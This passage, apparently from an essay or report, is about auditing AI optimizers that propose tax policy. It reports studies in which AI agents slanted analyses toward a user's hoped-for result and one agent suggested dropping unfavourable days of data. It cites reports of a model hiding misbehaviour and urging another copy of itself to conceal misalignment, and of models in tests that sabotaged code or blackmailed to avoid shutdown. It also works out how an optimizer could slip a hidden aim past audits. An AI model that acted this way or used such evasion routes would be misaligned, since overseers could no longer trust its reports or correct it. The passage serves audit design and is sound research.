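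Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The gap shrank to 0.8 points. Since the shuffled data contained no real effect, the remaining gap must have come from the agents' choices.

In the logs, the gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents decided what to try next. When a simple model showed a negative effect, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for that effect. A pro-immigration agent that saw nearly the same estimate attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Both responses are reasonable. The agents' choice of which model to report then widened the gap further. An optimizer that tries many tax schedules and proposes one can also influence the result in both ways, through its choice of what to try next and its choice of which schedule to propose.

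Most of the slanted analyses passed review. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts approved 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis but not the 99 alternatives, much as an elasticity-range auditor sees only the proposed rate. But the human experts often disagreed, so their approval is a fairly loose standard. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so anyone who disliked a result could easily afford another.

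Miao and colleagues also compared the human researchers' results with those of 4,392 agent analyses that had passed review. If the human results had been typical, 5% would have fallen in the most extreme 5% of the agents' distribution, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the humans and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents never tried, and those methods could produce unusual results without any selection.

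### When a stated belief changes little

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) studied the same immigration question but got a different result about the effect of a researcher's beliefs. They ran the agents Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt and 20 times each with a prompt stating that the researcher believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The stated belief changed the agents' methods, but the average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

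The two studies measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that an agent fitted, which leaves out the effect of choosing one model to report. They also compared a biased agent with a neutral one, which should give a smaller gap than comparing two agents with opposite biases. Their agents ran on newer AI models and didn't have to complete ten rounds of search. A belief probably slants results mainly when an agent searches for a long time and reports one chosen model, but nobody has varied these features separately.

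An explicit instruction had a much larger effect. In a third condition, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, compared with two under the neutral prompt. Its estimates still changed little, with the share that was negative and statistically significant rising from 19% to 26%.

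Claude Code changed its conclusions mostly by not stating in advance what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, some of its plans set such a rule, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. Under the new instruction, 12 of the 20 plans set no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in support. An auditor who checked only the estimates would have seen almost no change. Codex, given the same instruction, went from three supportive runs to only five, so systems vary a lot in how far they follow such an instruction.

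In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) likewise found that instructions affected results more than beliefs did, in nearly 5,000 runs. They used four language models and three datasets, on red cards in soccer, programmers working with AI tools, and television news. Whether the prompt described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But when the prompt openly encouraged a search for confirmation, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when the prompt called the hypothesis implausible.

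In this study, a separate AI auditor read the whole record of each run, including the code and the intermediate results. It rejected more than half of the runs whose prompts asked for confirmation and just over a fifth of the others. The audit narrowed the differences between prompts but did not remove them. An elasticity-range auditor has far less information, so it would probably miss the same kind of slant more often.

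### Capable models and willing users

None of these datasets has a known right answer, so the studies can show that conclusions change but not that they move away from the truth. Allen and Peterson addressed this by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged, with a known merger effect. They tested 14 language models with neutral prompts and with prompts that hinted at a desired result. The models most likely to be right under neutral prompts were often the ones that hints could sway most.

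Allen and Peterson suggest that a capable model sees more ways to analyze the data and is better at guessing what the user hopes for. If they are right, a government that chose its tax planner for accuracy on neutral problems might get one that was easier to steer. But fourteen models are too few to establish a general rule, and developers might be able to remove the weakness through training.

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for instance by political topic, and then run statistics on the labels. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a dishonest researcher could get a wrong result by choosing the model and the prompt. Even with only the seven best models, the researcher could produce a false positive in about 70% of the cases where there was no real effect, and hide the effect in about 68% of the cases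 where there was one. These figures don't show how many researchers do this.

Some evidence comes from real use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in some sessions the agent recommended tricks such as removing the readings from unfavorable days. One user asked it to find valid reasons to drop a date. The paper gives no rate, so the problem could be rare, but it occurred without researchers writing prompts to provoke it.

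In most of these cases, the bias came from a person's request or an assigned belief. The cases are therefore good evidence that AI systems will use permitted discretion on a user's behalf, but weaker evidence that they would do so for aims of their own. The first possibility may be more urgent for a government. An official who wanted a top tax rate of 62.5% might only have to ask an ordinary optimizer, with no hidden objective, for a defensible analysis that supports that rate.

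### Deliberate concealment

The reviewers in Miao and colleagues' study approved most of the reports without knowing which belief each agent had received. The agents had no instruction to hide anything, so a slanted choice can pass a review without any deception. If a tax proposal passed an audit and later turned out to favor some group, that would not prove the optimizer had concealed anything.

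Evidence of actual concealment comes from other settings. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehavior. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with its developers' intentions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes test scenarios in which leading models sabotaged code or assisted fraud. In similar tests a year earlier, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

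These findings make it harder to dismiss the adversarial optimizer as impossible. But favoring top earners through a series of tax proposals is a much larger task than hiding a mistake or sabotaging one piece of code. The optimizer would need to know the audit's band and the simulator's errors, and keep the same aim from one proposal to the next. None of the tests required this combination, and none involved designing a policy.

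METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring caught it and would probably catch more serious problems too. METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether they have, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR could at least read the model's reasoning, and so could learn far more than an auditor can from a tax rate.

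## Audits that leave less room

Some audits make an optimizer's motives matter less. The auditor can search for the most harmful policy that would pass, settle in advance how to treat uncertain elasticities, score the proposed policy in simulators the optimizer has never seen, or introduce it in stages and compare the results with recorded predictions.

### Searching for the worst policy that passes

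The undetected gain is a maximum, so an auditor can estimate it before any proposal arrives. The auditor lists possible hidden objectives, such as higher after-tax income for one income group, region or industry. For each objective, the auditor runs its own search over every policy that would pass and records the largest gain it finds.

For example, suppose a country's only income tax is a rate $t$ on income above a threshold $K$. The government needs a fixed sum and wants to exempt as much income as possible, so an honest optimizer looks for the highest threshold that still raises the sum. If top incomes follow a Pareto distribution with parameter $a$, total income above the threshold is proportional to $K^{1-a}$. With $a = 1.5$ and an elasticity of 0.25, revenue is proportional to $t(1-t)^{0.375}K^{-0.5}$. The honest rate is the one that maximizes revenue, 73%, and suppose the resulting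 threshold is $400,000.

The audit passes any rate between 62.5% and 85% as long as the tax still raises the required sum. To find the most that a passing policy could do for someone who earns $y$ dollars, the auditor minimizes that person's tax bill:

$$\min_{t,\,K}\; t\,(y-K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0.625 \le t \le 0.85, \quad t(1-t)^{0.375}K^{-0.5} \ge R_0 ,$$

where $R_0$ is the value of the revenue expression under the honest policy. For any given rate, the best threshold for this person is the highest one that still raises enough money. The auditor only has to try each rate in the band with its highest threshold.

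| Hidden objective | Rate | Threshold | Undetected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tax for someone earning $10 million | 62.5% | $375,000 | $966,000 a year |
| Lower tax for someone earning $450,000 | 71% | $399,500 | $320 a year |

This audit leaves almost no room for an optimizer to favor people just above the threshold, but an optimizer that favors the very rich can still cut their tax by 14%. People earning less than about $550,000 would pay for the cut, because the lower threshold costs them more than the lower rate saves them.

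The auditor can also use the search to compare possible checks. If the law fixed the threshold at $400,000, only a rate of 73% would raise the required sum, and the undetected gain would be zero. If the auditor checked the rate but not revenue, the optimizer could move the threshold to $10 million and save its favored taxpayer about $7 million. Raising the lower edge of the band from 62.5% to 67% would cut the gain from $966,000 to about $544,000, but the audit would also reject more honest proposals.

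Researchers who audit machine-learning systems for discrimination have developed similar methods. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes the audit as a game between an auditor and a company. The auditor chooses which cases to test, and the company then deploys a model that is consistent with the test results but treats two groups as unequally as possible. The auditor tries to choose cases that minimize this inequality, and a tax auditor could choose its checks in the same way.

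*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) measures how much unfairness a platform can hide without crossing the auditor's detection threshold. In one of the cases it presents, that amount falls to zero as the audit budget grows, but in the others the platform can still hide some unfairness even with the largest budget.

The search's main weakness is that someone has to list the objectives and the margins. An auditor with data on incomes but not on industries would never find a rule that favors football clubs. The search would also miss performance partnerships, the invented legal form with a 20% tax rate, unless someone had written them into the model as a possible setting and let simulated people move income into them.

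The result is also only a lower bound, because the optimizer may search better than the auditor. A large undetected gain means the audit is weak, but it is not evidence that a particular optimizer has a hidden aim.

The small example takes a fraction of a second to solve. A full search in Gather-Trade-Build could need a separate training run for every hidden objective on the list, each about as long as the billion steps over which Zheng and colleagues phased in taxes.

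### Choosing one rate for all the elasticities

The auditor could instead stop the optimizer from choosing an elasticity. Economists usually calculate the best policy for their preferred elasticity and then check whether the result changes much with other values. *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness* (Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl, 2020) proposes giving every plausible elasticity a probability and choosing the tax schedule with the highest expected welfare. The paper aims to improve policy, not to guard against a dishonest optimizer. But if someone else sets the probabilities and the welfare weights, the optimizer can't pick a favorable elasticity from a range.

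To get probabilities, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed nine prominent public finance economists. They asked about the effect of tax changes of more than five percentage points in the United States after at least 30 years, and each economist divided 100% among six ranges of elasticities. These are the averages:

| Elasticity of taxable income | Value used in the model | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
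| Below 0.1 | 0.10 | 11.7% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 21.3% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 33.8% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | 21.0% |
| 1 to 2 | 1.50 | 8.4% |
| Above 2 | 2.50 | 3.8% |

The economists put a third of the probability on elasticities above 0.5, but the audit's range, taken from the survey by Saez and colleagues, stops at 0.40. The economists' mean of 0.57, with a Pareto parameter of 1.5, would justify a top rate of 54%, which the audit would reject. The two sources don't quite contradict each other, because most of the studies behind the 0.12 to 0.40 range measured responses over a few years rather than 30.

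Uncertainty changes the best tax as well. For a flat tax, Lockwood and colleagues derive the formula

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{-\mathrm{Cov}(g,\; y/\bar y)}{\bar e\,\bigl[\,1+\mathrm{Cov}(e_s/\bar e,\; \bar y_s/\bar y)\bigr]} .$$

Here $g$ is the value society places on an extra dollar for a person with income $y$. The numerator is larger when this value falls faster as income rises. In the denominator, $\bar e$ is the average elasticity, $e_s$ is one possible elasticity, and $\bar y_s$ is average income if $e_s$ is the true elasticity. When a reform raises taxes, incomes fall more if the elasticity is higher, so the covariance in the denominator is negative and the best rate is higher than it would be if the elasticity were certain to equal its average.

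The running example shows the same effect. Suppose the top rate is now 50%, the government wants as much revenue as possible, and the nine economists' probabilities $\pi_s$ apply to top earners. The government then chooses the $t$ that maximizes

$$\sum_s \pi_s\, t\left(\frac{1-t}{0.5}\right)^{a e_s} .$$

The resulting rate is about 56%, two percentage points above the 54% that follows from the mean elasticity. If the elasticity turns out to be 2.5, much of the income has already disappeared at 54%, so raising the rate slightly removes less additional income.

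In their full model, Lockwood and colleagues find that uncertainty raises marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by about seven percentage points, compared with a schedule based on the mean elasticity. Average tax rates fall by one to five points at lower incomes. The expected welfare gain is worth $138 billion a year, or 0.7% of consumption. These figures are for a government that can run a deficit if the elasticity proves high, as long as its budget balances on average across the possible elasticities. If the budget must balance at every elasticity, marginal rates at higher incomes rise by about five points and the gain shrinks to $37 billion. People can then end up worse off than under the mean-elasticity schedule if the elasticity is very high, with the largest loss at 1.5.

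Someone still has to choose the probabilities, and rare cases have a large influence on the result. The two highest ranges in the economists' answers have a combined probability of 12%. If an official dismissed them as implausible and scaled up the rest, the revenue-maximizing rate in the running example would rise from 56% to 64%. With nine respondents, 12% is only slightly more than one person's weight. A larger survey, published by an outside body before anyone designs a tax, would be much harder to steer and would cost little compared with the revenue at stake.

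Fixing the elasticities does not protect against gains through other settings. The optimizer could accept the 56% and still propose a new kind of tax-free income.

### Planning for the worst case

A government that distrusts everyone's probabilities could instead use the max-min rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible result is best. Bhandari, Borovička and Yao (2025), in *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity*, apply this rule to income tax. After the government chooses a tax schedule, an imaginary opponent changes the population in the most damaging way, within a limit on how far it may differ statistically from the expected one.

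A tax on the rich raises much of its revenue from few people, so the opponent does the most damage by making high earners scarcer or more responsive to tax. The government protects itself by relying on them less. When Bhandari and colleagues let the opponent change the distribution of earning ability, the best marginal rate peaks at 57.5%, for people with 7.5 times the average income, and eventually falls to zero at higher incomes. Output rises by about 2%, but transfers to the poorest households fall by more than 8%.

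They then keep the distribution of ability fixed and treat the elasticities as uncertain, with the nine economists' answers as the expected case. They limit the opponent so that the worst-case elasticity for people earning about $5 million matches the 2.6 to 3.0 that Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu estimated from California's 2012 tax increase.

| What the opponent can change | Marginal rate at 100 times average income, no opponent | With an opponent |
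|---|---|---|
| Earning ability, usual measure of statistical distance | 70% | 41% |
| Earning ability, another measure of distance | 70% | 59% |
| Elasticities | 68% | 24% |

The gap between 41% and 59% comes from how the opponent's limit is defined. The second measure keeps the top tail of incomes thick even in the worst case, so there are always some very rich people to tax. This choice changes the rate by 18 percentage points, though few legislators would have an opinion on it.

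The same survey of economists therefore supports higher top rates in one paper and much lower ones in the other. Bhandari and colleagues explain that the two papers make different comparisons. Lockwood and colleagues start from a single known elasticity and add uncertainty about its value, treating the probabilities as reliable, while Bhandari and colleagues start with those probabilities and add the fear that the probabilities are wrong, especially for the rich.

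Worst-case planning can also favor progressive taxes. Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, considers a government that doesn't know all the ways people can earn money, including risky ones. If marginal rates fall as income rises, people gain from gambling because the extra income in an unusually good year is taxed at a lower rate. In the worst case, they take gambles that reduce tax revenue without improving their own welfare. The agents in Gather-Trade-Build exploited falling marginal rates by bunching their income into some years. Vairo proves that a tax schedule whose marginal rates never fall can always achieve the best worst-case outcome for the government.

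Under a max-min rule, an official who wanted low top rates could therefore choose to worry about how the rich respond, while one who wanted high rates could choose to worry about risky income. Either could cite a serious paper.

In a simpler example that uses the audit's own range, the current rate is 50% and the elasticity lies between 0.12 and 0.40. The worst case for any tax increase is 0.40, so the max-min rate is 62.5%. An optimizer that secretly favored top earners would pick the same rate. Another rule, minimax regret, measures how far each policy falls short of the best one at each elasticity, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the government measures the shortfall as a share of attainable revenue, that rule gives a rate of about 73%.

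A max-min answer often depends on where someone set the bounds on the allowed assumptions. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) applies two rules to monetary policy: max-min, which limits the worst loss, and a rule that limits regret. The worst case lay exactly on the bounds in 98% of the simulated draws under max-min, but inside them in 75% under the regret rule.

Minimax regret has a different weakness, which *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out: the people who propose the options can game it. Suppose a government is choosing between policies A and B, with these revenues in billions of dollars:

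| Policy | Revenue if the elasticity is low | Revenue if the elasticity is high |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 9 |

With only A and B available, A can fall short of the better policy by at most 2 and B by at most 3, so the government picks A. An optimizer that prefers B then adds C to the list. If the elasticity is high, A falls short of C by 5, while B never falls short by more than 3. The government switches to B, although nobody wanted C. To prevent this, the auditor would have to set the list of options, or at least keep the optimizer from adding to it.

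Minimax regret is also hard to compute. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that researchers know exact solutions for very few problems, and offers a numerical method to approximate minimax regret rules.

Expected welfare with published probabilities is probably the best of these rules for an audit, because outsiders can argue about a probability of 12% more easily than about a measure of statistical distance. But choosing the rule before seeing the resulting rates matters more than which rule is chosen, because an optimizer or its developers could exploit any of the three if they could choose afterward.

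### Simulators the optimizer never saw

An auditor can test a tax proposal in simulators that the optimizer never used, much as machine-learning researchers routinely test a model on data held back during training. Several teams independently build simulators of the economy. The optimizer works with only one simulator, and the auditor scores its proposal in the others. If the forecast gain mostly disappears, the optimizer has probably exploited an error in its own simulator.

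How well this works depends on how much of the error the simulators share. Write the score of policy $p$ in simulator $j$ as

$$S_j(p) = V(p) + c(p) + u_j(p),$$

where $V$ is the policy's true value, $c$ is an error common to all the simulators, and $u_j$ is an error in simulator $j$ alone. The optimizer looks for a high score in its own simulator, so it tends to find policies for which both errors are positive. In the other simulators, the individual errors differ and average out, but $c(p)$ is still there.

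Suppose an optimizer compares 1,000 equally good policies, and the errors in their simulated scores are normal with a standard deviation of $1 billion. The winner will look about $3.2 billion better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If half of the error variance is common to all simulators, the winner's average score in the other simulators will be about $1.6 billion lower. The remaining $1.6 billion of illusory gain will appear in every simulator, however many the auditor uses.

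Independent teams can easily make the same errors because they read the same surveys of elasticities, fit their models to the same tax records and leave out the same responses, on which nobody has good data. Even excellent income data don't always reveal these errors. In Bhandari and colleagues' model with uncertain elasticities, the average elasticity of people with about 100 times the average income is 0.59 in the expected case and nearly 3 in the worst case, but the two cases would be hard to tell apart from income data alone. Ten teams could therefore reproduce the observed distribution of incomes almost perfectly and all be wrong about how the rich would respond.

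New rules are even harder to audit. A simulator built last year doesn't include performance partnerships, so each team would have to add them and guess how widely people would use them. The auditor should ask the teams to make these guesses separately. If the guesses range from 1% to 40% of top incomes, the auditor has good reason to doubt the optimizer's forecast, even though none of the guesses is evidence about real taxpayers.

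The optimizer must not learn the other simulators' weaknesses. Every score it receives reveals something about them, and after enough resubmissions they become part of its training. An auditor could keep a pool of simulators and draw a few at random for each proposal. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyzes a comparable arrangement for fairness audits. A company that knows which cases the auditor will test can behave well on those alone, but if the auditor secretly draws them at random from 2,000 candidates, the company has to improve its treatment of the whole pool to be confident of passing. A pool of tax simulators would be far smaller, since each might take a team many months to build.

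A policy can also pass in every simulator and still serve a hidden aim. In the running example, even accurate simulators would show only a 3% revenue loss from a top rate of 62.5%, so the auditor also has to ask for the policy's effects on each group.

### Introducing the policy in stages

A simulator can leave out a response that real taxpayers will show if they have enough time. The government could therefore introduce a policy in steps and continue only if the results match predictions made beforehand. Before the first step, the optimizer or its developers would record forecasts of how much income top earners will report, how many will leave, how much income they will relabel and how much tax they will pay. Each forecast needs a date, a range and a rule for what happens if the result falls outside that range.

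This works best when the forecast is far off and the error shows up quickly. The simulated forecast for performance partnerships was $8,000 per top earner. If the first year's tax returns show $100,000, the auditor can see that the forecast was wrong without an elasticity estimate, and the government can close the scheme before more people join.

Small differences are much harder to detect. Suppose the first step raises the top rate from 50% to 55%. Reported income should fall by 1.3% if the ETI is 0.12 and by 4.1% if it is 0.40. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs a standard error of about one percentage point. If top incomes vary by 3% a year for unrelated reasons, even after comparison with a similar untaxed group, the auditor would need about nine independent comparisons, which would take about nine years in one country that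 takes one step a year.

A single jump from 50% to 73% would be far more informative. Income would fall by about 7% at the low elasticity and 22% at the high one, a difference an auditor could see within a year. But the government would be taking the whole risk that the stages were meant to limit.

Trying the tax in several randomly chosen regions would give a government more comparisons for measuring how much people work and relabel income under it. But moves between regions would make people seem more willing to leave the country than they are.

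Early results can mislead in both directions. If people take income early to avoid the new rate, the first results will look much worse than the later ones. Migration is gradual, so the first results will understate it. Suppose the true migration elasticity is 0.30, and each year a fifth of the people who would eventually leave but haven't yet done so go. The break-even value for an increase from 50% to 73% is 0.24, but after two years the measured elasticity would be only 0.11, and the increase would look safe. The estimate wouldn't pass 0.24 until the eighth year.

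Changes in career choice could take decades to show, and no government will wait that long before its second step. Vairo also notes that tax schedules tend to be rigid, which limits governments' ability to experiment with them.

An optimizer with a hidden aim could exploit the trial period by proposing a tax break that starts in year six, after the last scheduled check, or a generous residence rule that nobody can use until they have spent three years abroad. The auditor should require every part of the policy to be in force during the trial, or give each late provision its own trial. The forecast ranges also need a maximum width, since a forecast that top earners will move between 0% and 50% of their income into partnerships would almost certainly come true.

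A trial is useful only if the government can undo what it has tried. Parliament can restore an old tax rate in a day, but people who have sold their homes and moved to Monaco may not come back. Tax breaks are also hard to undo, because the people who receive them will campaign to keep them. It helps if each new provision expires automatically unless the results support it, so that the government doesn't have to overcome that opposition to end it.

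Raising the rate in steps loses revenue if the policy is good. With an ETI of 0.25 and no migration, a rate of 55% raises 6% more from the top bracket than the current 50%, while 73% raises 16% more. Each year spent at the first step, 55%, would cost the government about a tenth of what the bracket now brings in.

### Matching the audit to the concealment

An auditor can add tests of the total effect and counts of choices near an edge to any of these audits. The table shows how each design handles the three ways an optimizer can use the room that an elasticity-range audit leaves.

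| Audit | Settling at the favorable edge | Tuning several settings together | Moving the gain to an unchecked margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own search | Measures the possible gain, so the auditor can decide whether to narrow the band | Finds harmful combinations of the settings in the model | Misses any margin or beneficiary that nobody listed |
| Elasticities and decision rule fixed in advance | Removes the choice of elasticity, but only if outsiders set the probabilities and welfare weights first | Helps only with settings that the rule determines | Little help |
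| Simulators the optimizer never saw | Little help unless the auditor asks who gains | Exposes combinations that exploit one simulator's errors | Helps if at least one simulator includes the response |
| Introduction in stages with recorded predictions | Weak, because small differences in elasticity take years to detect | Reveals shifts between groups if the predictions cover those groups | Strong for fast responses such as relabeling, weak for slow ones such as migration |
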